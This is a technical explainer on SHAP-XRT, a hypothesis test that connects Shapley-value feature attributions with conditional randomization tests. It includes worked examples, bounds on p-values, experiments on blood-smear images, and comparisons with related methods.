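# SHAP-XRT and the statistical meaning of Shapley values

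## What do a Shapley value and a conditional independence test each say about a feature?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature, such as a patient's age or a patch of an image, a score that is positive if the feature raised the model's output and negative if it lowered it. These scores are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 as a rule for dividing what a group of players gains by working together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on that rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Statisticians usually judge features by conditional independence instead. By that standard, a feature is unimportant if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known.

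*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) sets out to connect Shapley values with conditional independence tests. It starts from the question of what a large Shapley value means. Its example is a model that supports diagnosis and treatment. For one patient, age gets a Shapley value of 0.30, blood pressure 0.15, weight 0.35 and height 0.20. Telling the clinician only about weight could mislead, because age scores nearly as high. Reporting every feature with a positive value would include all four, which wouldn't help the clinician understand the model's decision. The theory of Shapley values doesn't provide a cutoff between these extremes, or a way to tell how often a given cutoff would select a feature wrongly.

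Jacopo Teneggi and Beepul Bharti of Johns Hopkins University contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Jeremias Sulam, also of Johns Hopkins, and Yaniv Romano of the Technion in Israel. It was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2023. *From Shapley back to Pearson*, a first version dated June 2022 (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues), called the test SHAPLIT and used the terms of the Shapley value only to bound its p-values from above. The published version renames the test and adds bounds from below and a result about the Shapley value as a whole.

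### Sharing out a gain

A cooperative game has n players and a function v that gives, for every coalition C of players, the amount v(C) that its members can obtain together. When player j joins coalition C, the total changes by v(C ∪ {j}) − v(C), which is j's marginal contribution to C. That amount depends on who is already there. A left-hand glove is worth nothing to a coalition without a right-hand one. The Shapley value therefore averages over all the coalitions that j could join:

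φ(j) = Σ w(C) · [v(C ∪ {j}) − v(C)], where w(C) = |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every coalition C that does not contain j, including the empty one, and |C| is the number of members in C.

The weights look arbitrary but have a simple origin. Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, in an order picked at random. Then w(C) is the probability that j, on arriving, finds exactly the members of C inside. Since j is as likely to come first as second or last, each coalition size gets the same total weight, 1/n, and the coalitions of that size split it evenly. With three players, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, the coalition of both other players has 1/3, and each single player has 1/6. One sentence in the paper by Teneggi and colleagues describes the weights as uniform over all subsets, which would make them 1/4 each. Their formula is the correct one, and it is uniform over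 sizes. (With two players the two descriptions agree, because there is only one coalition of each size.)

Shapley's argument for this particular average was that no other rule satisfies a short list of axioms. Teneggi and colleagues give four:

- Additivity, which most authors call efficiency: the players' values sum to v of the full group, so the rule hands out the whole gain.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
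- Symmetry: two players who make the same contribution to every coalition get the same value.
- Linearity: if the players take part in two games, their values for the combined game are the sums of their values in each.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three axioms, because its version of efficiency already covers players who contribute nothing. The axioms determine how to divide a total, whether it is a profit, a taxi fare or a prediction. None of them concerns data, chance or error.

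### Turning a prediction into a game

To apply the rule to a model f and an input x, SHAP treats the features of x as the players and the model's output as the gain. Most models cannot run on only some of their inputs, so the missing features need replacement values. These should look like real data without revealing the values they replace.

Teneggi and colleagues, following Lundberg and Lee, hold the features in C at their observed values, draw the others at random from their distribution given those values, and define v(C) as the model's average output over many draws. For the patient above, with C = {age, weight}, one would draw blood pressure and height as they occur among people of that age and weight, run the model on each completed record, and average the outputs. Researchers disagree over whether the draws should take the observed features into account at all. The marginal contribution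 of feature j to C, written γ, is the change in the model's average output when j is added to the features held at their observed values.

When no features are held, v is the model's average output over the population, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. When all of them are held, no randomness remains and v is f(x). The SHAP values of one input therefore sum to the difference between its prediction and the base value. The clinical example is stylised, because its four scores sum to exactly 1, and a model with outputs between 0 and 1 could produce them only if its output were 1 for this patient and 0 on average.

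SHAP values can be negative, whereas shares in the textbook game are usually nonnegative. Exact SHAP values are also slow to compute, because each of n features can join 2^(n−1) coalitions of the others. That is 8 coalitions for four features and more than half a million for twenty, so practical software approximates the values.

A model with two features is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose each feature independently equals 1 with probability 0.1, and the model outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1 and 0 otherwise. The features could represent two rare warning signs, either of which triggers an alert. The input to explain is (1, 0), where the first sign is present and the second is absent. Explaining it requires computing four averages.

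| Features held at their observed values | Still random | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 |
| First (at 1) | Second | 1 |
| Second (at 0) | First | 0.1 |
| Both | Neither | 1 |

Each feature can join two coalitions, the empty one and the one that holds the other feature, and both have weight 1/2. So:

φ(1) = ½ (1 − 0.19) + ½ (1 − 0.1) = 0.405 + 0.45 = 0.855

φ(2) = ½ (0.1 − 0.19) + ½ (1 − 1) = −0.045 + 0 = −0.045

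The two Shapley values sum to 0.81, which is the prediction of 1 minus the base value of 0.19. The first feature gets slightly more than the whole difference, and the second gets −0.045. If the first feature is unknown, learning that the second is 0 rules out one of the two ways to trigger an alert and lowers the average output by 0.09. If the first feature is already known to be 1, the second makes no difference. The second feature's Shapley value is the average of −0.09 and 0, and readers can't tell from that average alone which coalition produced the effect.

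### Testing whether a feature matters

A hypothesis test is used to decide whether to reject a null hypothesis, which is a statement of "no effect". The test produces a p-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is less than or equal to any level α with probability at most α. Someone who rejects whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will therefore reject a true null hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time. This mistake is called a Type I error. This guarantee does not cover false null hypotheses, and the probability of rejecting one of those is called the test's power.

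The usual null hypothesis in feature selection is conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if neither provides any information about the other once the third is known. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) call a feature "null" if the outcome Y is independent of it given all the other features.

Conditioning on the other features can make a feature look less important or more important. A feature with no influence of its own can look important merely because it is correlated with one that has influence. A feature can also look useless until the others are known. In an example from Candès and colleagues, Y is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins comes up heads. Neither coin alone helps predict Y, but once one coin is known, the other determines Y.

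The definition counts only information that no other feature supplies, so if a data set contains two exact copies of an informative feature, both are null. SHAP instead divides credit among the features. If it draws missing features from their distribution given the observed ones, the two copies would receive equal shares by symmetry.

A test for conditional independence naturally starts with a statistic that tends to be large when the feature matters, such as the size of its coefficient in a regression. The test must then determine how large that statistic would be by chance alone. The classical approach assumes a formula for how the outcome depends on the features and then uses large-sample theory, which can be very inaccurate. Candès and colleagues simulated data sets with 500 observations and 200 features and computed the standard logistic-regression p-value for a feature that had no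 effect. The p-value was at or below 0.05 in 17 to 19 percent of the runs, depending on the setting, rather than the expected 5 percent.

Their alternative is the conditional randomization test, or CRT, which appeared in the journal version of their paper in 2018. It manufactures the comparison it needs. Given a table of observations, each with its features and its outcome, the test of feature j goes as follows:

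1. Choose any statistic T that measures how important feature j seems to be, and compute it on the real data.
2. Make a fake column for feature j. For each observation, draw a new value from the distribution of feature j given that observation's other features, without looking at the outcome. Leave everything else in the table alone.
3. Recompute T with the fake column in place of the real one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K fake statistics.
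5. Count how many of them are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

With K = 99 fake columns, the p-value is 3/100 if two of them do at least as well as the real one. If none does, it is 1/100, the smallest possible value for this K.

If feature j is null, the outcome adds no information about it once the other features are known. Its distribution given the other features and the outcome is therefore the same as its distribution given the other features alone, which is the distribution the fake values are drawn from. The real column is then one more draw from that distribution, so its statistic is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all K + 1, ties aside. The chance that it lands in the top 5 percent is at most 5 percent. This holds for any sample size and any choice of T. A poor choice of T reduces power but does not raise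 the rate of false alarms.

The argument does need the distribution in step 2. Candès and colleagues assume that the joint distribution of the features is known, but assume nothing about how the outcome depends on them. They describe this as shifting the burden of knowledge, since classical methods model the outcome and not the features. The approach works well where experimenters set the features, as in gene knockout studies, or where records without outcomes are plentiful. In genetics, for instance, many studies collect the same genetic variables and measure different diseases. Elsewhere one has to estimate the distribution, and then the exact guarantee no longer applies. Statisticians are still working on this problem. *Multivariate conditional randomisation tests with unknown covariate parameters* (2025), for example, deals with feature distributions whose parameters are unknown.

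The other drawback is the amount of computation. If T comes from a fitted model, the model has to be refitted for every fake column of every feature. Candès and colleagues judged this impractical for genetic data with hundreds of thousands of features. They put most of their effort into knockoffs, a method that needs less computation because it makes one set of fake features and uses it for all the comparisons at once.

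### Two different objects

Running a CRT on the clinician's four features and reporting the ones with small p-values would answer a different question from SHAP. The outcome in a CRT is something that happened to people, such as whether they had the disease, and the null hypothesis is about the population they came from. SHAP concerns one patient and one fixed model. Its calculation doesn't use the real outcome, so a model that is wrong about every patient still has well-defined SHAP values. The model's output for a given patient is also fixed, so all the randomness in SHAP comes from filling in the features outside the coalition.

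Replacing the real outcome with the model's output removes only part of the gap. In the example with two warning signs, neither feature is then null, because each determines the output whenever the other is 0, which is 90 percent of the time. A CRT with enough data and a suitable statistic would correctly reject both null hypotheses. But for the input (1, 0), the second feature has no effect once the first is held at 1, and a test over the whole population cannot show that.

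## How does SHAP-XRT test a feature, and how is its p-value tied to SHAP?

SHAP-XRT, the SHAPley EXplanation Randomization Test, adapts the CRT to a single input and a fixed model. For the clinician's patient, we might test whether age affects the model's output once blood pressure and weight are known. We can complete the record by keeping the patient's blood pressure and weight and drawing age and height at random, or by keeping age as well and drawing only height. Repeating each procedure many times gives two distributions of model outputs, and the null hypothesis is that they are identical.

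In general, the test needs a feature j and a coalition C that doesn't contain it. Let A be the model's output with both C and j fixed at their observed values, and B its output with only C fixed. Both outputs are random because the remaining features are. The null hypothesis is:

H₀: A and B have the same distribution.

In this notation, the marginal contribution γ is E[A] − E[B]. SHAP and the test therefore use the same random outputs, but SHAP compares only their means. Teneggi and colleagues assume that outputs lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do. For a model with several classes, they use the probability of one class.

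### The procedure

The user first picks a statistic T, such as the mean, the number K of null draws and the number L of outputs per draw. The test then runs as follows:

1. Fix C and j at their observed values, draw the other features L times, and run the model on the L completed inputs.
2. Apply T to these L outputs to get a single number, t. If L is 1, t can simply be the output.
3. Release feature j. With only C fixed, draw the other features L times, run the model, and apply T again. The result is a null statistic.
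4. Repeat step 3 until there are K null statistics.
5. As in the CRT, the p-value is the number of null statistics at least as large as t, plus 1, divided by K + 1.

This takes (K + 1) × L runs of the model and no retraining.

If the null hypothesis is true, all K + 1 batches of outputs are independent draws from one distribution. They are therefore exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. As in the CRT, the p-value is valid because t is equally likely to take any place in the ranking and ties can only raise the p-value. This is Theorem 1 of the paper, and it holds for any choice of T, K and L. The added 1 counts t itself. Without it, the p-value would be 0 whenever t ranked first, which can happen even when the null hypothesis is true.

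A conditional randomization test (CRT) compares real data with artificial draws, so drawing from the wrong distribution can cause false alarms. SHAP-XRT compares two sets of artificial draws, so a poor estimate of the feature distribution does not raise the false alarm rate. However, the null hypothesis then concerns that estimate rather than real patients.

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, had already proposed a test for single inputs, the Interpretability Randomization Test. It replaces a group of features with random draws given all the others, and checks whether the original output is unusually large by comparison. It could test age only with blood pressure, weight and height fixed. SHAP-XRT tests one feature at a time but works with any coalition, as the Shapley value requires. If C contains every feature except j, fixing j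 as well leaves nothing to draw, so A is the prediction f(x) and SHAP-XRT reduces to the older test.

Burns and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the model's original output tends to be no larger than its outputs after replacement. They chose not to test conditional independence with the model's output in place of the real outcome because, they argued, a neural network's output changes at least slightly with every feature, so that null hypothesis is always false. SHAP-XRT's null hypothesis requires exact equality, so it is open to the same objection. With everything but j fixed, it is true only if redrawing j never changes the prediction.

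### From marginal contributions to p-values

The link to SHAP is Theorem 2, which covers the simplest version of the test, where L is 1 and t is a single output. Let Γ = A − B be the random change in output, so that γ is its average. Each null output is at least as large as t with probability P(Γ ≤ 0). Averaging the p-value over all the random draws gives

E[p] = (1 + K · P(Γ ≤ 0)) / (K + 1).

The next step is to bound P(Γ ≤ 0) when only γ is known. Since Γ can't exceed 1, the variable Z = 1 − Γ is never negative. Its average is 1 − γ, and it is 1 or more exactly when Γ ≤ 0. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative variable is at least 1 is no greater than its average. Hence P(Γ ≤ 0) ≤ 1 − γ, and

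E[p] ≤ 1 − γ · K / (K + 1).

A large marginal contribution thus forces the expected p-value down. For negative γ, Teneggi and colleagues also derive a bound from below. They combine the Paley–Zygmund inequality, which limits how rarely a variable can exceed a fraction of its mean, with the Bhatia–Davis inequality, which limits the variance of a bounded variable. The result is P(Γ ≤ 0) ≥ γ², and so

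E[p] ≥ (1 + K · γ²) / (K + 1).

When γ is strictly between −1 and 0, a shorter argument raises the paper's lower bound on P(Γ ≤ 0) from γ² to |γ|. Γ is never less than −1, and its positive values can only raise its average, so for the average to be as low as γ, Γ must be zero or negative with probability at least |γ|. If γ is −0.3, for example, P(Γ ≤ 0) is at least 0.3, where the paper's bound gives 0.09.

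From their two bounds, with K large, the paper distinguishes three cases for a test at level α:

- If γ is above 1 − α, the expected p-value is below α, and one can expect to reject the null hypothesis.
- If γ is below −√α, the expected p-value is above α, and one should not expect to reject.
- Anything in between is "noninformative", because the expected p-value could fall on either side of α.

At the 5 percent level the cutoffs are 0.95 and −0.22. The stronger lower bound moves the negative cutoff to −0.05 but leaves the positive one at 0.95, so a feature still has to raise the average output by 95 percent of the whole scale before the theorem predicts a rejection. Rejection also requires K to be at least 19, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1).

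### A decisive feature that does not pass

In the example with two warning signs and the input (1, 0), fixing the first sign at 1 makes every output 1, so t = 1. A null output is 1 with probability 0.19 if nothing else is fixed, and with probability 0.1 if the second sign is fixed at 0. With K = 99 and L = 1, the expected p-values are

(1 + 99 × 0.19) / 100 = 0.198 and (1 + 99 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.109.

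Both are exactly at the upper bound of Theorem 2, because Γ is always 0 or 1 here, which makes Markov's inequality an equality. Neither is below 0.05. Rejecting at that level requires that at most 4 of the 99 null outputs equal 1, which happens in about 2.5 percent of runs with the second sign fixed and in roughly 1 run in 80,000 with nothing else fixed. Raising K makes rejection even rarer, because the p-value approaches 0.1 or 0.19.

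A single output of 1 isn't unusual enough. Larger batches solve this because, if T is the mean of L outputs, a null statistic equals t only when all L null outputs are 1.

| Already fixed | γ of the first sign | Expected p-value, L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 | 0.198 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| Second sign (at 0) | 0.90 | 0.109 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

The one-draw test is weak for every model. Suppose the inputs to explain come from the same population as the random draws. The observed value of feature j is then a random draw given the features in C, so over many inputs a single output A has the same distribution as B. By the reasoning behind Theorem 1, the test at the 5 percent level rejects for at most 5 percent of these inputs on average, whatever the model, feature or coalition. This limit does not apply to larger batches, because all L outputs used to compute t share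 one observed value of j, while the null batches mix many values.

A similar limit applies to γ. For given values of the features in C, E[A] averages to E[B] over the population. A γ of 0.95 or more requires E[A] to be at least 0.95 and E[B] to be at most 0.05, so at most 0.05/0.95, or 5.3 percent, of the inputs can meet both conditions.

### What a marginal contribution shows about the null hypothesis

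Theorem 2 limits the average p-value over repeated runs of the test, but the p-value of any one run can be far from that average. In the example, γ is 0.9 with the second sign fixed, the expected p-value is 0.109, and the test rejects in 2.5 percent of runs. A different feature value might be so rare that it almost never appears in the null draws. If fixing it makes the output 1 in 90 percent of draws, and the output without it is almost always 0, then γ is again about 0.9 and the expected p-value about 0.109. But the p-value is 0.01 in 90 percent of runs and 1 in the rest, so the test usually rejects.

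A user who knows γ exactly doesn't need the test to refute the null hypothesis. Two identical distributions have identical means, so any γ other than zero proves that A and B differ. In the example, the values 0.81 and 0.9 are enough to refute the null. The "noninformative" range therefore describes the weakness of the one-draw test. A γ of 0.4 proves that the null hypothesis is false, even though it is a poor guide to the test's result.

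In practice, software estimates γ from random draws, so the estimate can differ from zero by chance even when the true γ is zero. Suppose the software averages A − B over 1,000 independent pairs of draws. Each difference lies between −1 and 1. If the true γ is zero, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the estimate exceeds a value s with probability at most exp(−1000 s²/2). This bound equals 0.05 at s ≈ 0.08, so an estimate above 0.08 is enough to reject at the 5 percent level, compared with the theorem's cutoff of 0.95.

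The converse does not hold, because γ can be zero when the null hypothesis is false. For example, a model might use only one feature and output 0, ½ or 1 when that feature is low, medium or high, with all three equally common. For an input with the medium value, fixing the feature always gives ½, while leaving it random gives ½ only on average. Both γ and the feature's SHAP value are therefore zero, even though the model depends on this feature alone. A test based on the mean would also miss the difference, but Theorem 1 allows other statistics, and one that grows as the outputs in a batch become more similar would detect it.

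As the batch size L grows, the two means converge to E[A] and E[B], and any positive γ, however small, leads to the smallest possible p-value. With batches of ten million outputs, an increase of 0.001 in the average output would be enough. In a study of patients, the number of patients limits how small an effect a test can detect, but here the user sets L, and the limit is computing time. Since a neural network responds at least slightly to nearly any change in its input, a user with enough computing time could reject almost every null hypothesis with a positive γ. With large batches, a small p-value therefore indicates that the feature has some effect, and γ is the better guide to its size.

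The test is also one-sided and checks only for features that raise the output. For the input (1, 0), fixing the second sign at 0 while the first is still random lowers the average output from 0.19 to 0.1. The null hypothesis is therefore false, but the expected p-value is 0.92 with K = 99 and L = 1. Teneggi and colleagues suggest testing for features that lower the output by using 1 − f instead of f. That change alone lowers the expected p-value only to 0.83, but using the mean of 1,000 outputs as well lowers it to 0.01. Someone who tests both directions and keeps the smaller p-value has to double it. Once the first sign is fixed at 1, every null statistic ties with t, so the p-value is 1 in both directions.

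### Two simulations

The paper's first simulation uses a known model with six features in three pairs. In each pair, the first feature is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. The second has mean 3 if the first exceeds 3, which happens about 2 percent of the time, and mean −1 otherwise. The model adds the six features, counting the second feature of the first pair twice, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Teneggi and colleagues tested that double-weighted feature with the other two pairs fixed. They computed γ and the p-value for 1,000 inputs with K = 100 and plotted the inputs with γ of zero or more against the upper bound. Then they changed the feature's weight from 2 to −2 and plotted the inputs with negative γ against the lower bound. The plots illustrate the theorem but add little evidence for it because it has already been proved.

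For the same model, they used 5,000 inputs and 100 repetitions of the test to estimate how often γ is at least 1 − α when the test rejects at level α. This frequency matters more to a user who wants to rely on γ instead of running the test. At the 5 percent level, γ must reach 0.95, which here requires an unusually high value of the tested feature and unusually low values in the other pairs. That combination is so rare under these distributions that the cutoff misses nearly all of the test's rejections.

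The second simulation uses two trained networks and artificial images, each made of four 7-by-7-pixel patches in a two-by-two grid. Each patch has a 0.16 probability of containing a cross and otherwise contains only noise. An image is positive if it has at least one cross, as half of them do. One network is convolutional and applies the same filter to every patch, so it has to learn the cross only once. The other is fully connected and has to learn the cross separately at each position.

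The researchers used 320 test images and five training runs, with K = 100,000 and L = 1. They varied the number of training images and, for networks trained on 320,000 images, the noise in the test images. They measured power as the share of false null hypotheses for which 1 − γ was at most 0.05. The null hypothesis is false when the tested patch has a cross and no patch in C does. The paper plots the results as curves for the two networks but does not discuss them in its text.

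The meaning of those curves depends on how the missing patches were filled in. Suppose a network never makes a mistake, the tested patch has a cross, and the other three patches are fixed and have none. The network's output is then 1. If the tested patch is redrawn as the paper's definition requires, it contains a cross 16 percent of the time, so γ is 0.84 and 1 − γ is 0.16. With no other patch fixed, γ is 0.5. A perfect network would therefore have zero power at the 5 percent level. On test images with the same noise as the draws, no network could have power above about 33 percent, because at most 5.3 percent of inputs can reach a γ of 0.95 and 16 percent have a cross in the tested patch. Higher power would require replacement patches with almost no crosses, and the paper's account of this experiment includes no rule for drawing such patches.

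## Does a large Shapley value show that a feature matters, and what would test it better?

A feature has one SHAP-XRT test for each coalition it can join, so age has eight tests in the clinical example with four features. Suppose a user runs all eight at the 5 percent level with separate random draws and reports age if at least one test rejects. If age has no effect at all, the chance of a false alarm can reach 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent.

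Teneggi and colleagues therefore define a global null hypothesis for each feature, namely that the feature has no effect on the distribution of the model's output given every coalition. It is false if the feature has an effect given at least one coalition. The hypothesis is global because it covers all coalitions, but it still concerns a single input.

### Averaging the p-values

Lemma 1 of the paper combines the separate p-values into one for the global null hypothesis. It takes their average, with the same weights as the Shapley value, and doubles it:

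p(j) = 2 · Σ w(C) · p(C)

The lemma follows from a result that Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang published in 2020, which holds for any dependence between the p-values. A plain average of p-values is not always a valid p-value. For example, suppose one p-value, P, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a second equals 0.1 − P when P is at most 0.1 and P otherwise. Each is valid alone, but their average is exactly 0.05 whenever P is at most 0.1, so a test at the 0.05 level would reject a true null hypothesis 10 percent of the time.

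Twice the average of the p-values is always a valid p-value. Let M be the average and a any level up to ½. Whenever M ≤ a, the quantity 2 · max(0, 1 − M/(2a)) is at least 1, so the probability that M ≤ a is at most the expected value of that quantity. Because the quantity is a convex function of M, it is no larger than the average of the same function applied to each p-value separately. For a p-value spread evenly between 0 and 1, the function has expected value 2a. The probability that M ≤ a is therefore at most 2a, so twice the average is at most 2a with probability at most 2a, as validity requires.

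Corollary 1 brings in the Shapley value. By Theorem 2, the expected p-value for each coalition is at most 1 − γ · K/(K + 1). The weighted average of the γ's is the Shapley value φ, so

E[p(j)] ≤ 2 · (1 − φ · K/(K + 1)).

For this bound to be 0.05 or less, φ must be at least 0.975 when K is large, and 0.985 when K is 99. In the clinical example, weight has the highest Shapley value, 0.35. Its bound is 2 × 0.65 = 1.3, which is uninformative because a p-value need not exceed 1. The other three features have bounds between 1.4 and 1.7. Any Shapley value of 0.5 or less gives an uninformative bound, so the corollary can't help the clinician choose among the four features.

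### Values near 1 and near −1

Corollary 2 concerns the individual tests behind an extreme Shapley value. A Shapley value is a weighted average of marginal contributions, none of which can exceed 1, so it can be close to 1 only if every contribution with a noticeable weight is also close to 1. If the Shapley value φ is at least 1 − ε, the contribution to coalition C, which has weight w(C), is at least 1 − ε/w(C). Theorem 2 then gives an upper bound on the expected p-value of that coalition's test.

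The corollary's guarantee is weakest for the coalition with the smallest weight. With four features, that weight is 1/12, so the corollary guarantees a positive contribution to every coalition only if φ is above 11/12, or about 0.917. To expect every test to reject at the 5 percent level, φ must be about 0.996. With 16 features, the smallest weight is 1/102,960, so φ must be within about 0.00001 of 1 to guarantee a positive contribution to every coalition, but the empty coalition has a larger weight of 1/16, so a φ above 15/16 is enough for that one.

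When the Shapley value is near −1, the same argument shows that every contribution is strongly negative and every expected p-value is large. A contribution near −1 means that fixing the feature takes the output from almost 1 to almost 0, which is as large an effect as a feature can have. The p-values are large only because the test is one-sided. If 1 − f replaces f, the first half of the corollary predicts rejections. Teneggi and colleagues are therefore mistaken to conclude that such a feature "does not contribute to the distribution of the response" given any coalition.

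### Infected cells in blood smears

Teneggi and colleagues tried the tests on BBBC041, a public collection of 1,425 microscope images of healthy and malaria-infected blood. The task was to detect whether an image contains at least one trophozoite, a form of the malaria parasite. They took ResNet18, an image network trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on 80 percent of the images. It classified more than 99 percent of the rest correctly. They treated the four quadrants of an image as its features. Each quadrant then has only eight coalitions of the other three to consider, so its Shapley value can be computed exactly.

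One image had a single infected cell, in the upper right quadrant. That quadrant had a Shapley value of about 1, and all eight of its tests rejected. Another image had infected cells in two quadrants, each with a value of about 0.5. Whichever infected quadrant joins the coalition first raises the output from about 0 to about 1, and the other then adds nothing. Half of each infected quadrant's tests rejected, the ones where the coalition left out the other infected quadrant. The global null hypothesis is false for both quadrants, but a value of 0.5 gives a bound of 1, so the corollary gives no grounds for rejecting it. Teneggi and colleagues report this as a weakness of the Shapley value as a test.

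In a follow-up they divided an image with six trophozoites into 16 patches and ran all 32,768 tests for each of two patches, one infected and one clean. Tests of the infected patch tended to reject when the coalition consisted of clean patches, while no test of the clean patch rejected. If each trophozoite had a patch to itself, a perfect detector would give each infected patch a Shapley value of only 1/6, and that value would shrink with more infected cells even though they make the diagnosis more certain.

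The experiment filled in missing quadrants with one fixed image, the average of the training images, as many SHAP programs do, instead of drawing replacements at random. This limits what the p-values can show. The outputs with and without the tested quadrant are both fixed numbers, so all the null statistics are equal, and the p-value is 1/(K + 1) if including the quadrant raises the output at all and 1 if it doesn't. A rise from 0.0010 to 0.0011 gives the same p-value as a rise from 0 to 1. Since a network's output rarely stays exactly the same, one would expect some rejections for the clean patch too. The software may have ignored tiny differences, but the paper mentions no such tolerance.

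The average image also made a Shapley value near 1 possible, because the network's output for it was about 0. The paper's own definition uses random draws from real images, which would make the base value about 0.49, since about 49 percent of the smears are positive. An infected quadrant could then add at most 0.51 to the empty coalition, which has weight ¼, and at most 1 to any other coalition. Its Shapley value could not exceed ¼ × 0.51 + ¾, or about 0.88, so no quadrant in this collection could reach the cutoff of 0.975.

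### Why averaging hides the evidence

The second blood smear has a simple counterpart in the example with two warning signs. For the input (1, 1), both signs are present and each has a Shapley value of 0.405. Take the first sign, with the mean as the statistic, L = 20 and K = 99:

- With nothing else fixed, the p-value is 0.01, as it was for the input (1, 0).
- With the second sign fixed at 1, every output is 1 whether or not the first sign is fixed. All the statistics tie, and the p-value is 1.

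Lemma 1 combines these into 2 × (½ × 0.01 + ½ × 1) = 1.01. Raising K or L doesn't help, because the second p-value alone contributes 1 to the total.

The Bonferroni correction, a standard way to account for multiple tests, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. It is valid because the chance that at least one of two tests gives a false positive is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. Here the corrected p-value is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so we reject the global null hypothesis at the 5 percent level.

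The average p-value is poorly suited to testing the global null hypothesis, which is false if even one coalition has an effect. The average is small only if nearly every coalition shows an effect. With four features, a single p-value above 0.3 prevents rejection at the 5 percent level, even if the other seven are practically zero.

Bonferroni correction takes a lot of computation when there are many features. With 32,768 tests, the smallest p-value has to be about 0.0000015 or less, which requires more than 655,000 null draws per test. Dividing each p-value by its Shapley weight, instead of multiplying it by the number of tests, is also valid because the weights sum to 1. The p-value of the empty coalition is then multiplied by only 16, so 319 null draws can be enough. This works for a feature that has an effect by itself, but a feature that matters only in combination with others would still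 need many draws.

The Shapley value can also be used directly. Since a non-zero γ refutes the null hypothesis for its coalition, any non-zero exact Shapley value refutes the global null hypothesis. An estimated value can be tested by putting the features in random order, holding those before feature j at their observed values, and drawing one output with j fixed and one without. The average difference over 1,000 such pairs estimates the Shapley value. Under the global null hypothesis each difference averages zero, so the Hoeffding bound used earlier for γ applies again, and an estimate above 0.08 rejects at the 5 percent level, whereas Corollary 1 requires a value of 0.975.

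If the clinician's four scores were estimates of this kind, all four would pass, even after correcting for testing four features. A better test therefore determines whether each feature has an effect, but the clinician would still have the same four features to report.

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, replace the average of a feature's contributions across coalitions with the minimum, so that a feature counts only if it adds something to every coalition. They mainly apply this to real outcomes in a population, to leave out redundant features. In one example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, although X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known. The minimum is zero for X₁ and X₂ and positive for X₃.

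This amounts to using the largest p-value instead of the smallest. Zheng and Raskutti also consider the intermediate requirement that a feature matter in at least a chosen number of the orderings tested. They ran 100 simulations on each of four models with 20 features and 3,000 observations, and their methods selected features more accurately than three standard ones. On the linear model, the sets selected in different runs had an average overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.71 for a method that drops one feature at a time. When they repeated that method on subsamples, it did about as well on three of the four models but took much longer.

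Using the minimum assumes that a feature with no effect given some other features will still have none when more are added. The two coins described earlier violate this assumption because they predict the outcome only together. Both would have a minimum of zero, so the method would discard them.

Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, also objects that Shapley values do not test whether a contribution is statistically significant. Instead of using SHAP, Salem runs the CRT with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables.

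### Betting against the null hypothesis

*Testing Semantic Importance via Betting* (Teneggi and Sulam, NeurIPS 2024) changes both the features and the way the test gathers evidence. Its features are concepts that people can name. A radiologist may want to know whether a model took the size of a lung nodule into account, which a score for a patch of pixels doesn't show. Vision-language models such as CLIP represent images and words as vectors in the same space, so we can measure the amount of "stripes" in an image by how closely the image's vector lines up with the word's vector.

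For each concept, Teneggi and Sulam define three null hypotheses about the output of a fixed classifier:

- Over a population of images, the output is independent of the concept.
- Over a population, the output is independent of the concept given all the other concepts. The output for "dog" may depend on "stick", for example, but not once "tail" and "paws" are known.
- For one image and a chosen set of its concepts, also fixing this concept leaves the distribution of the output unchanged. This is the SHAP-XRT null hypothesis with concepts in place of input features.

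The test of the third hypothesis works like a series of bets. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the software draws one output with the concept fixed and one without. A scoring function, learned from earlier rounds, gives higher scores to outputs that look typical of the first kind. The payoff κ lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the first output scores higher. The bettor stakes a fraction v of the current wealth W, chosen before the draw, and the wealth becomes

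W · (1 + v · κ).

If the null hypothesis is true, the two outputs are interchangeable, so a gain is as likely as a loss of the same size and no betting strategy can make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The test rejects at the 5 percent level as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and the user can check after every round without raising the rate of false alarms. The scoring function can pick up any kind of difference, so the test also detects concepts that lower the output.

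Wealth can grow quickly in the warning signs example. For the input (1, 1) with nothing else fixed, the output is always 1 when the first sign is fixed and is 1 in 19 percent of draws when it isn't. Suppose the score is the output itself and each bet stakes half the wealth. Teneggi and Sulam compute the payoff with tanh, so it is tanh(1) = 0.76 when the outputs differ and 0 when they tie. Each win multiplies the wealth by 1.38, so it passes 20 after ten wins, which take about 12 rounds, or 25 runs of the model. SHAP-XRT with K = 19 and L = 3 needs 60 runs and rejects 88 percent of the time. A real betting test would be slower because it has to learn the scoring function.

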